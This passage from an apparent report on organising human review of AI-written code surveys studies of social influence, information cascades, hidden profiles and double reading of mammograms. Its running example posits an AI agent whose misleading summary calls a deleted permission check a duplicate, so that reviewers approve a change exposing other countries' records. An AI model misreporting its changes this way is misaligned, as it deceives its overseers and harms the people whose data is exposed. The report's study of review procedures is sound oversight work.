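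Lorenz and colleagues report that contact made the estimates much more alike but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. In a footnote, they add that the error did fall slightly, especially with averaged information. They attribute this to the screen showing the ordinary mean, which was higher than most of the guesses, while the geometric mean was too low on all six questions. The display happened to pull people towards the truth, but with other questions it might have pulled them away. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) argues more generally that the effect of contact depends on how people's first estimates are spread.

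After the students saw one another's estimates, the truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's twelve estimates from lowest to highest. They gave the group six points if the truth lay between the sixth and seventh estimates, fewer points the further out it lay, and none if it lay outside the range. Seeing one another's estimates lowered the score by about one point. A manager who assumed that the answer was somewhere in the middle would have been misled more often after this exchange than before it.

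The students also rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after the first and fifth estimates. Their certainty rose more when they saw one another's answers than when they didn't, although the group's average estimate was hardly any better.

It may not matter much whether people see every answer or only a summary. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found that full and averaged information improved accuracy by similar amounts, although the truth moved further towards the edge of the group's range of answers with averaged information.

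### Farrell's objection

Farrell (2011) reanalysed the 2011 experiment's data in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* and pointed out that individual students' estimates got better when they saw other people's, though the experiment is not famous for this result. He also suggested that the students' higher confidence went with higher earnings.

Individuals' estimates can improve while their average stays the same. Suppose a repair will take 12 days, and three engineers estimate 4, 10 and 16 days. Their average is 10, which is 2 days off. They then see the average and all adopt it. The engineer who said 4 goes from 8 days off to 2, and the one who said 16 goes from 4 days off to 2. The third engineer's estimate doesn't change, and the average is still 10.

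The general rule, known as the diversity prediction theorem, uses squared errors:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Diversity is the variance of the estimates. In the example, the average individual error is (64 + 4 + 16)/3 = 28 and the diversity is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. The difference, 4, is the squared error of the average estimate. Once everyone adopts that estimate, the average individual error is 4 and the diversity is 0, so the difference is still 4. If diversity falls and the error of the average estimate stays the same, the average individual error must fall by the same amount as diversity.

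In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut and the rest of the original team (2011) used this rule to accept Farrell's finding while denying that it rebutted their own. They were concerned about an outside decision-maker who consults a team of experts, sees that they are confident, and concludes that the truth lies between their answers. In the example, the truth lies between the engineers' first estimates but outside the range of their final ones. Rauhut and colleagues call this "collective tunnel vision".

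The reply's argument about confidence is weaker. Students learned what they had earned only after stating their confidence, so, according to the reply, earnings could not have caused it. But the students didn't need to see their earnings to suspect that moving towards the average of twelve guesses would improve their own. Each student was justified in becoming somewhat more confident, but a manager would be wrong to add up the twelve confident answers as if each were separate evidence.

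Whether members of a review team should see one another's estimates depends on who will use them. An engineer who will act on her own estimate should look at her colleagues' first. If a manager will combine the estimates, sharing them beforehand helps little and hides how uncertain the team was.

### Who can see whom

Lorenz's students all saw information about the whole group. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied the connections between people. They recruited participants online and put them in groups of 40. In 13 decentralised groups, each person was linked to four others. In 13 centralised groups, one person was linked to all the rest, who had no links to one another. In another eight groups, members had no contact with one another.

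Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar, or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone, then twice saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and revised their own. The screen looked the same in both kinds of network, so people could not tell whether the "average" came from four neighbours or from one central person.

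The table gives the error of the group's mean answer in standard deviations of people's first answers to each question, so that errors can be compared across questions.

| Group | Error before contact | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, when the central person's first answer lay on the true side of the group's mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, when it lay on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
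| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The error fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups. Unlike Lorenz and colleagues, Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that contact could improve the average itself. The gain was modest, about 11% of the original error. Individuals' average error fell more, from 0.99 to 0.76, as Farrell would have expected. In the groups without contact it fell only from 1.00 to 0.97, so a second chance to answer explains little of the improvement.

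The average improved because people who were further from the truth changed their answers more. Of two people equally far from their neighbours' average, the one with the larger error tended to move further. After the researchers adjusted for that distance, the correlation between a person's error and the size of their revision was 0.25. In the averaging model from the previous section, this means that accurate people give more weight to their own opinions, so the consensus moves towards their answers even if nobody knows who the accurate people are.

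This mechanism had little chance to work in a centralised group, where thirty-nine people saw only the central person's answer and moved towards it. That helped whenever the answer lay in the right direction from the group's mean, even if it was a poor one. Suppose the truth is 100, the group's mean is 80 and the central person says 130. That answer is further off than the mean, but it pulls the mean up towards the truth. An answer of 70 would be just as far off as 130, but would pull the mean down, away from the truth.

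Choosing a better central person would not have solved the problem on these tasks, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03 in the two sets of questions). Real reviewers probably differ more consistently. A security engineer, for example, should be better than her colleagues at finding deleted permission checks. A team that put her at the centre for security questions might do well, but the same arrangement would be risky for a fault outside her field.

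The central people's error fell from 0.98 to 0.78 because they saw the average of 39 other people's answers. A team lead who hears from everyone may therefore notice, correctly, that consulting the team improves his judgment, but not notice how his opinion affects theirs.

### When the answer is yes or no

A reviewer usually has to approve a change or flag it, and cannot move partway towards a colleague who disagrees. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) argue that this makes contact between reviewers much more dangerous. Numerical estimates converge on an average, but yes-or-no answers have no average to converge on. If people converge, they must do so on one of the two answers, and most of those who switch will come from the minority.

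In each of 60 trials, a group of 20 people answered a question, saw how the others had answered, and could then change their answers. A typical question was whether more or less than 60% of Americans think that science and technology improve our lives. Participants earned money for accurate answers. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups whose initial majority was right, and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 groups whose initial majority was wrong. The remaining group split evenly.

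Among the groups that changed, every group that started with a correct majority became more accurate, and 81% of those that started with a wrong majority became less accurate. In one trial, 53% of the group chose the wrong answer at first, and 74% chose it after they had seen one another's answers. One or two people could have reversed the first vote, but a manager who saw only the final vote would not have known it had been that close.

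The share of correct answers still rose by about 2.4 percentage points on average across the 59 groups with a majority. People who started out wrong also changed their answers more often than people who started out right (21% versus 13%). A similar tendency improved the group's estimate in the experiment with decentralised networks. Here it did not correct the groups whose majority started out wrong, because the tendency to side with the majority was stronger.

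These groups decided by majority, and the previous section's calculations suggest that a one-flag team would lose more when people change their answers. If one of five reviewers correctly flags a change, and she withdraws her flag 13% of the time after seeing four approvals, the team loses about one such warning in eight. The real loss would probably be larger, since the 13% includes many people whose group mostly agreed with them. A few colleagues might adopt her view instead, but people in a majority seldom switch. The team can avoid the loss by acting on the first verdicts and letting people add flags later but not withdraw them.

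When reviewers exchange probabilities or other numbers before voting, their vote can get worse even as their average estimate improves. Becker and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments with numerical estimates, including the one in Zürich and the one on networks, to see how people would have voted on whether the quantity was above or below some cut-off. In one group estimating the calories in a meal, 74% of the first estimates were below 600, when the true figure was 729. After people saw one another's estimates, the group's mean rose from 435 to 466, closer to the true figure, but the share of estimates below 600 also rose, to 84%, so more people would have voted for the wrong answer.

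This happens because a vote changes only when someone crosses the cut-off. People whose estimates were above 600 moved down towards the mean and crossed the cut-off, while people far below it moved up without reaching it. In general, the majority should grow unless the cut-off falls between the group's first median and its final mean. This rule correctly predicted 76% to 84% of the outcomes in the three data sets. The mean improved in more than half the trials in each set, including 72% of those from Zürich.

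Becker and colleagues therefore recommend that people who must vote do so independently. Where a group can choose its procedure, they suggest discussing the number and deciding from the average, without taking a yes-or-no vote. If contact is unavoidable, people could share facts and keep their verdicts to themselves. This suits code review well, because a colleague can check a statement like "This page can reach every country's records" but can only agree or disagree with "approved".

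### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Whether contact helps a yes-or-no vote depends largely on which side starts with the majority, so the worst items are those on which most people are confidently wrong. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) built an experiment around such items in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*. They distinguish difficult questions, which many people fail to answer correctly, from tricky ones, which many people answer wrongly without realising that they don't know. One of their tricky questions was the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, where most people find one wrong choice compelling.

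The 52 participants answered each of five questions ten times, and between rounds they saw the answers of the people they were linked to. A correct answer earned ten tokens, "I am not sure" earned six, and a wrong answer earned nothing, so guessing was worthwhile only for someone who thought she had more than a 60% chance of being right.

About 90% of the answers that started out correct were correct in later rounds. When people first said they were unsure, about half of their answers were correct by the end, compared with only about a quarter when they first answered wrongly. Groups often ended up wrong on the tricky questions, and contact made this worse. This happened even with the logic puzzles, which anyone could in principle have worked out again from scratch.

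People who said they were unsure may have differed in other ways from those who answered wrongly, and the questions that drew the two responses also differed. The result is still a reason to give reviewers an "unsure" option alongside "approve" and "flag". Without it, an unsure reviewer has to hide her doubt, and a colleague who sees her approval will think she was more confident than she was.

The deleted permission check could easily be a tricky item in this sense, because a reviewer who accepts the agent's misleading summary feels no doubt. Seeing that two colleagues approved can only make her more certain.

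### Answering one after another

In all these experiments, people gave an answer before they saw anyone else's. But in a queue of reviewers, everyone after the first sees earlier verdicts before forming her own. Economists have reproduced this situation, which led Ann, Bob and Carol into an information cascade in the previous section, in the laboratory.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, used two urns holding balls of two colours, one with twice as many of the first colour and the other with twice as many of the second. The experimenters picked one urn without telling participants which. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it and then announced a guess about the urn. Later participants heard the guess but did not see the ball. When the first few guesses leaned one way, later participants should have followed them whatever ball they had seen.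 In most such cases they did, and some of these runs of matching guesses, called cascades, settled on the wrong urn.

So cascades do occur, but people join them less readily than the theory assumes. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments of this type. When the evidence favoured following other people against one's own draw, participants earned 53% of what they could have earned, hardly more than if they had chosen at random. On average, people gave up their own information only when the odds were more than two to one that it was misleading, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

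Carol suppressed her doubt when she was 57% sure that the change was sound, odds of about 1.3 to one. The average participant in Weizsäcker's data would have trusted their own impression and flagged the change. This stubbornness makes a person more likely to be wrong, but it can help people later in the queue, as in the previous section's models.

Participants in these games know exactly how reliable their own draw is, whereas a junior reviewer looking at unfamiliar code does not know how reliable her own judgment is and may trust it less than she should.

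Frey and van de Rijt (2021) found in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* that seeing other people's verdicts can do harm even when people are stubborn. In their laboratory experiment, participants took turns saying which of two answers was correct, and only some could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer. Those who could see the tally were individually more accurate, but their majorities were more often wrong.

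The two results are compatible. Yang and Grenier (2025), in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, explain them with three groups of three people. When people work separately, two in each group are right, so six of the nine individuals and all three majorities are correct. When they can see a tally of earlier answers, two of the groups start with a correct answer and everyone follows it. In the third group, the person who would have been wrong happens to go first, someone follows, and only one person is right. Seven of nine individuals are now correct but only two of three majorities, because the two added correct votes went to groups that already had a correct majority, while the one lost vote reversed the third group's majority.

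A company that scored its reviewers individually would conclude from such figures that showing the tally was a good idea, because the harm appears only when whole panels are scored.

Frey and van de Rijt then ran a second experiment online with larger groups, to see whether a long enough queue corrects its early mistakes. It eventually did on easy questions, but on difficult ones wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves. Adding reviewers to the end of a queue would therefore help least with faults that are hard to spot, where extra reviewers are most needed.

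### Whether the order explains the disagreement

Frey and van de Rijt argue that seeing other people's answers helps if everyone votes independently first and revises afterwards, and harms if people vote in sequence. Yang and Grenier tried to show that a single account of individual behaviour can produce both outcomes. In their model, a person chooses the right answer with probability

(1 − w) × I + w × S(x)

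Here, I is her chance of being right alone, x is the share of other people's answers she has seen that were right, and w is the weight she gives to those answers. The function S amplifies majorities. Someone who relied only on the others and saw 60% of them choose an answer would choose it about 69% of the time.

If w is large enough, a group can settle at either of two levels of accuracy. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone and give three-quarters of the weight to others, the value that Yang and Grenier used to imitate the 60-trial experiment on yes-or-no questions. A large group then settles at 92% correct if its starting share of correct answers is above about 38%, and at 25% correct if it is below. If everyone votes separately first, the group starts at about 70% and improves. In a queue, the first answer is wrong 30% of the time, so the share of correct answers can easily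 start below 38%. The version of the model for queues gives less weight to other people when only a few have answered, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Yang and Grenier tested the prediction by reanalysing four published experiments, using only questions that people answering alone got right 40% to 60% of the time. In the three experiments where people answered in sequence, groups that could see earlier answers tended to cluster around two outcomes, one mostly right and one mostly wrong, while groups without contact clustered around one. In the fourth, where everyone answered at once and then revised, groups formed a single cluster with or without contact. Yang and Grenier attribute this to the experiment having only two rounds of revision. In their simulation, two clusters appeared after many more rounds.

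If they are right, whether a queue of reviewers approves a borderline change is partly luck. The same people in a different order might have rejected it, so ten approvals would depend more on who looked at the change first than on the change itself.

The reconciliation is plausible but not yet firm. Yang and Grenier chose the weights to make the simulations resemble the experiments, and the two match only in general shape. The original studies also measured different things. Becker and colleagues reported the share of people who were right, while Frey and van de Rijt's experiment found harm to the accuracy of majorities, which does not improve when an already correct majority grows.

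The model also predicts that a queue does better than separate votes on questions that most people get wrong, because an occasional correct first answer can sway a group that would otherwise have been wrong. Frey and van de Rijt left such questions out of their analysis. A team could hardly exploit this effect, since it would need to know beforehand which faults most of its reviewers would miss. A one-flag rule lets a lone correct reviewer's flag count even if she doesn't answer first.

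### Showing a tally or a few single answers

The largest of these experiments compared ways of displaying other people's answers. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. The topics included the age of a building, the emotion on a face and the result of an election. People answered in turn and saw either no other answers, the crowd's answer so far, the three most recent answers, or the answers of the three people who had reported the most confidence.

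When people had no contact, the crowd's answer to a question was on average better than about 65% of the individual answers. Over a whole topic of 20 questions, the crowd beat about 85% of individuals, because even the best individuals occasionally did badly and the crowd seldom did. A panel of reviewers might be valuable for the same reason, since it is less likely than its best member to do very badly.

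Showing people the crowd's answer so far made the crowd less accurate, but showing them three recent answers or three confident ones made no clear difference. Three separate answers may disagree and leave people to think for themselves, while the crowd's answer is a single conclusion that many others seem to support. The crowd's answer also carries early mistakes forward to everyone who comes later, whereas those mistakes soon disappear from a display of the latest three answers.

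Simoiu and colleagues compare their consensus display to rating sites, where people see the average score before they add their own. A row of approvals beside a code change works in much the same way. Rating sites and code review tools could hide earlier answers from people until they have given their own, and still show them to anyone who only wants to read them.

### How a quiz differs from review work

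A student who learns that others put the number of murders at 300 can do little with that information except move towards it. A reviewer who sees a colleague's flag can open the file and look again. If she does, the flag has led her to new evidence, and she is less swayed by other people's answers. An approval doesn't point her to anything specific to check. In practice, visible flags may therefore be more useful than these experiments suggest, and visible approvals no more useful.

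The participants were also anonymous strangers. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded group pressure, competition and authority, and described the influence they studied as mild. People who work together know who is usually right, which should help them decide whom to follow, but they may also defer to whoever writes their performance reviews. Familiarity could therefore make their answers more or less accurate, and a quiz among strangers can't show which effect is larger.

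Mistakes in these experiments cost people a few francs or dollars, and wrongly saying yes cost the same as wrongly saying no. Reviewers of AI output look for rare faults, and their two kinds of mistake have very unequal consequences. Both differences probably also affect how willing they are to flag something alone. Lorenz and colleagues found that contact did less harm when the questions were easier and people were more confident of their answers, so it may also do less harm among experienced reviewers checking routine changes.

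Finally, nobody was trying to make the groups fail. The closest case in the Zürich data was that some participants in the averaged-information condition entered an enormous number to see how far it would shift the group's mean. The researchers detected four of these "fun moves" and removed them from the analysis. A company cannot remove the misleading input afterwards if that input is an AI agent's own account of what it changed, because every reviewer reads the account before voting.

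## Experiments in which people discuss before they decide

Besides sharing their answers, people who talk before they decide can say how sure they are, mention something a colleague overlooked, or explain why an answer must be wrong. To measure what discussion adds, researchers compare a group that talks with a nominal group, whose members work alone and have their answers combined afterwards. Without that comparison, a talking group may look good simply because it contains several people.

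### Pairs who tell each other how sure they are

In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person had to say which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Then they learned which answer was right.

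The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is high if the person can answer reliably when the difference in contrast is small. In 15 pairs whose members were similarly sensitive, the pair was more sensitive than its better member. The table gives four theories of what partners pass on to each other and the sensitivity each predicts for the pair. The partners' own sensitivities are s₁ and s₂.

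| What the partners pass on | Pair's sensitivity | If both have 1 | If one has 1 and the other 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their answers, with a coin toss if they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Their answers, until they learn who is better and follow that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their answers and how sure they are | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What they saw, and separately how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

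Only the theory that partners share their confidence fitted all the results. It predicts that a pair will do worse than its better member if the other member is less than about 41% as sensitive as the better one. Someone who hears "I'm fairly sure" can't separate what her partner saw from how good his eyesight is, so the pair gives a much weaker observer's opinion too much weight.

To test this prediction, the team secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials in another 11 pairs. When one partner was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Unlike these partners, colleagues who know which of them is the expert may give her more weight and avoid some of the loss.

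Two more experiments tested conversation and feedback separately. In one, fourteen pairs learned the right answer after each trial but could share only their choices, and they did no better than their better member alone. In the other, eleven pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still did better than their better member alone. This is another reason to prefer an approval with a note, such as "but I'm not sure about the export page", to one without.

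### When the more confident person is wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained a similar benefit without any conversation. Thirty-eight people did the same visual task alone and rated their confidence in each answer. Koriat paired them on paper, adjusted for some people being more confident in general, and took the more confident answer from each pair. These nominal pairs were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident answer from three people raised accuracy to 71.9%. For a task like this, asking reviewers to rate their confidence on the review form might provide much of the benefit of a meeting.

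The method fails when the confident people are wrong. Koriat found that confidence follows the popularity of an answer more closely than its correctness. If two people disagree about whether Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra, for example, the more confident person is more likely to be wrong.

Koriat asked people to compare the sizes of lines and shapes in pictures. On pictures that most people judged correctly, the more confident of a pair's two answers was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the better member of the pair. On pictures that most people judged wrongly, the more confident answer was right 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member. The less confident answer was right more often on these pictures (31.9%), but nobody could have known beforehand when to prefer it.

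These pairs never met, so the figures apply to conversation only if pairs who talk also follow the more confident person. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* concludes from Koriat's studies that pairs keep relying on confidence even when it misleads them. When a team discusses the deleted permission check, two reviewers who trust the agent's summary might then prevail over a third who can say only that something looks odd.

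A one-flag rule counts a hesitant flag as much as a confident one. If the two members of a pair made unrelated errors, at least one of them would be right about 45% of the time on the pictures that most people judged wrongly, more than twice as often as the more confident member was. As before, the rule also produces more false alarms.

### Clues that nobody holds alone

The partners in Bahrami's experiments normally looked at the same displays, but reviewers often know different things. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus designed a task, now known as a hidden profile, for this situation. Each member starts with facts that favour a wrong answer, and only the group's combined facts favour the right one.

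The deleted permission check becomes a hidden profile if the three reviewers know the following:

| Fact | Developer | Database engineer | Security engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automated tests pass | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| The agent's summary calls the check a duplicate | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| Staff in every country can open the export page | Knows | – | – |
| The page can reach records from every country | – | Knows | – |
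| Nothing else in the program limits what the page returns | – | – | Knows |

Each reviewer has two reasons to approve the change and one fact that might matter but is harmless by itself. If they just count the reasons for and against, all three approve. Because nobody flags the change, no voting rule can help a nominal group here, not even a one-flag rule. But anyone who hears the three individually harmless facts together can see that the change lets staff in one country export another country's records.

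A conversation may still not bring those facts together, even if nobody is secretive or biased. Suppose each of three reviewers mentions any given fact she knows 40% of the time. A fact that all three know will then come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), because any of them could mention it. A fact that only one of them knows will come up 40% of the time, and all three clues will come up in the same meeting only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). Even if each reviewer mentions 80% of what she knows, the group will hear all three clues in only about half its meetings.

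Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies spanning 25 years. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one person knew. Groups that mentioned a larger share of the facts known to only one person tended to make better decisions.

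That comparison shows how much the groups lost by starting with divided information. Whether the discussion helped depends on how the same people would have done without it. *Process gains in group decision making* finds that real groups did better than their members had on average before the discussion, but worse than they could have done without faults in the discussion itself.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, but each member saw only some of them. If each good fact counts as 1 and each bad one as −1, the best city scored 6 on the full list and the runner-up scored 2. But on every member's own list, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2. If members had counted this way and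 voted without talking, they would all have chosen the runner-up.

Of the 70 groups that had no help, 31% chose the best city. This is far better than that vote would have done, but no better than picking one of the three cities at random. In 60% of these groups, members mentioned enough facts to favor the best city, so many groups chose wrongly despite having the evidence they needed.

In another 70 groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o model acted as a facilitator and prompted quiet members by name. These groups brought up about three more facts on average, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. Only 23% of the assisted groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Samples of this size could miss a modest effect on decisions, but there is no sign that bringing out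 more facts was enough to improve them.

Part of the difficulty is how individuals treat facts they learn after forming a preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had participants study their own facts about job candidates. Instead of holding a discussion, participants then read a record of one in which every fact came up. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. As the paper's title suggests, people judge new facts in light of what they already prefer. Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best option, but the groups found it less often than they would have by guessing.

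These results complicate the advice to record separate verdicts before talking, because a reviewer who records a verdict may commit to it before she has heard the others' clues. A team might reduce this risk by having reviewers write down what they know and what they checked, as well as their verdicts. Somebody could then combine the facts into one list before anyone argues for a verdict. This procedure is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it.

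Code review also has an advantage over choosing a city, because reviewers can test for a suspected fault. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer of their members' separate clues if they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer. A reviewer who suspects a permission fault can log in as a user from one country and try to export another country's records. If the export works, she has proved the fault exists, however sure her colleagues were that it didn't.

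### Several small groups kept apart

For numerical estimates, the largest gain from discussion came from combining several separate conversations. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, each person answered all eight again.

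The researchers compared the groups' agreed answers with the average first answer of the same number of people. One group was no more accurate than five people answering alone, and two groups were no more accurate than ten, but three groups were more accurate than 15. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people whose groups had complete data.

Four discussions can add a lot even though one adds nothing, because averaging evens out the differences between groups. Suppose a tower is 300 metres high and people answering alone guess 240 on average. Adding more people brings the average closer to 240, so it will still be about 60 metres too low. Now suppose discussion raises the typical group's answer to 280, but individual groups' answers range from 200 to 360. A single group could easily be more than 60 metres off, but the average of four will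 usually be closer to 280, and so closer to the truth.

The data showed the same pattern. The groups' agreed answers had less systematic error than the average of their members' first answers. After the discussion, answers were more alike within each group but further apart between groups. Each conversation seems to have moved its group in a different direction, and averaging several groups' answers cancelled much of the difference.

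When the researchers averaged people's final answers, taking each person from a different group gave 26% less error than taking whole groups of five. Averaging the final answers of just five people, each from a different group, was also more accurate than averaging everyone's first answers. So five reviewers from different meetings are more useful than five from the same meeting.

Answers to questions people did not discuss improved by less than 3%, so a second try does not explain the gain. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers at the event. The students said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreement. They may have overstated this, but none of seven simple rules for combining the first answers, such as following the most confident person, reproduced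 the groups' accuracy. In Lorenz's experiment in Zürich, students saw one another's numbers but not the reasons for them, and their group average improved very little.

A review team of five would form only one group, and the experiment gives no reason to expect its discussion to beat five separate estimates. An organisation with twenty reviewers could split them into four groups and keep the groups apart until each has reached a verdict. If each group independently missed one faulty change in five, all four would miss the same change only 0.16% of the time. Putting all twenty reviewers in one meeting would remove that protection, and giving every group the same misleading summary would weaken it.

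### Contact that comes and goes

Reviewers can also alternate between working alone and looking at one another's work. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with groups of three people, who each had 17 attempts at finding the shortest route through 25 cities. In some groups, members could see the other two people's latest routes on every attempt, in others on every third attempt, and in others never. Members could not talk, but they could see the length of each route they were shown. The groups whose members never saw one another's routes serve as the nominal groups.

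| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Average quality of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Intermittent | 48.3% | 27.5 | As good as with constant contact |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

The best arrangement depends on what the team needs. With constant contact, people with poor routes copied better ones, so the average route was good. But the group also tried fewer routes, and its best route was worse than in either of the other conditions. Intermittent contact gave a good average without making the best route worse. It did not clearly beat separate work at finding the shortest route, since the difference (48.3% versus 44.1%) was not statistically significant.

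A one-flag team needs only one person to find the fault, so best performance matters more than average performance. The result is therefore a reason to avoid constant contact, such as a shared screen on which reviewers watch one another work, and a weaker reason to prefer intermittent contact to none.

Even the person with the best route in a group benefited from seeing the others' routes after working apart for a while, because a worse route could still contain useful stretches that hers lacked. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly approved a change may have opened a file that nobody else looked at.

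The advantage of intermittent contact disappeared when people could reload their own best earlier route. All three kinds of group then found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. People explored less when they could return to a saved route, so the breaks produced less varied routes. Time apart may therefore help reviewers less if they all spend it repeating their usual checks.

The players could also see immediately from a route's length whether it was an improvement. Reviewers have no such measure of whether an approval is correct, so they may copy a bad one more readily than the players copied a bad route.

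### When talking adds only agreement

Discussion adds information when it reveals something that a count of verdicts would miss, such as a hesitant reviewer's doubt, a clue that only one person holds, or an argument that others can check. If three reviewers have read the same summary and looked at the same files, they may have nothing like this to share. They can still end up agreeing because one of them sounds sure or because two outnumber the third.

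Some experiments have found that communicating does not improve accuracy, or even reduces it. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, people looking for targets in realistic pictures made many more errors when they could communicate in pairs than when they worked alone. This contrasts sharply with Bahrami's result on another visual task, though pairs in the later experiment communicated in a controlled way instead of talking freely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that discussion also left accuracy almost unchanged when people judged debates between AI systems.

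If reviewers record their verdicts and reasons before they meet, a team can later check whether they were persuaded or just went along with the others. Anyone who changes her verdict after the meeting can add the fact or argument that persuaded her. If her only reason is that the others disagreed, her new verdict is not further evidence, and a manager would do better to count her original one.

Agreement can also make a team less willing to listen to outsiders. Minson and Mueller, as quoted in *When two heads are worse than one* (2012), found that people who made estimates in pairs gave less weight to outside opinions than people who worked alone, because they were more confident in their own estimates. The pairs were no better at judging whether their own estimate or the outsider's was more accurate. If they had given outside opinions as much weight as the people working alone did, their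 final estimates would have been significantly more accurate. Two engineers who have discussed a change and agreed to approve it may therefore be harder to persuade when a colleague in another office reports seeing records she should not be able to open.

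## Evidence from working review systems

Hospitals, research funders and forecasting websites have long asked several people to judge the same case. Some let reviewers see one another's verdicts, some don't, and a few have tried both. The most useful records come from fields where people later learn the right answer, for example when a woman with a clear scan develops cancer or a company publishes its earnings.

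### Two readers for every mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall is like a flag on a code change. Passing a woman who has cancer is a miss, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. In some clinics the second reader can see the first reader's decision. In others the software hides it, which radiologists call blinded reading.

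In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) found only one study that had directly compared blinded and non-blinded reading in a screening programme. It covered 87,487 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands between 2009 and 2011, and the radiologists switched between the two methods every month. The programme used a one-flag rule, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

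| | First verdict hidden | First verdict visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 83% | 76% |

The results point in the same direction as the earlier calculations for one-flag teams. When the second reader could see the first verdict, the programme raised fewer false alarms but missed a larger share of the cancers. Per 1,000 women, hiding the verdict led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found at screening. About one in five of the extra recalls found a cancer, roughly the same rate as for recalls in general.

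The study's difference in cancers found per 1,000 women could be due to chance, although the difference in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. The researchers also alternated the methods by month instead of assigning women at random. The radiologists always knew which method they were using, so they may have looked more carefully when they couldn't see a colleague's opinion.

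Under a one-flag rule, the programme recalls a woman if either reader flags her mammogram, so a second reader who copies a recall doesn't change the outcome. If copying explains the missed cancers, second readers must have passed mammograms because they saw that a colleague had passed them. The records fit this explanation. In a slightly smaller set of mammograms from the same programme, readers disagreed on 830 recalls when reading was blinded and 346 when the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, in groups of about the same size.

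### When a third person settles disagreements

If the two readers at an English clinic disagree about whether to recall a woman, a third reader or a small group decides. This is called arbitration. Cooper and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. For about a third of the women, the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision.

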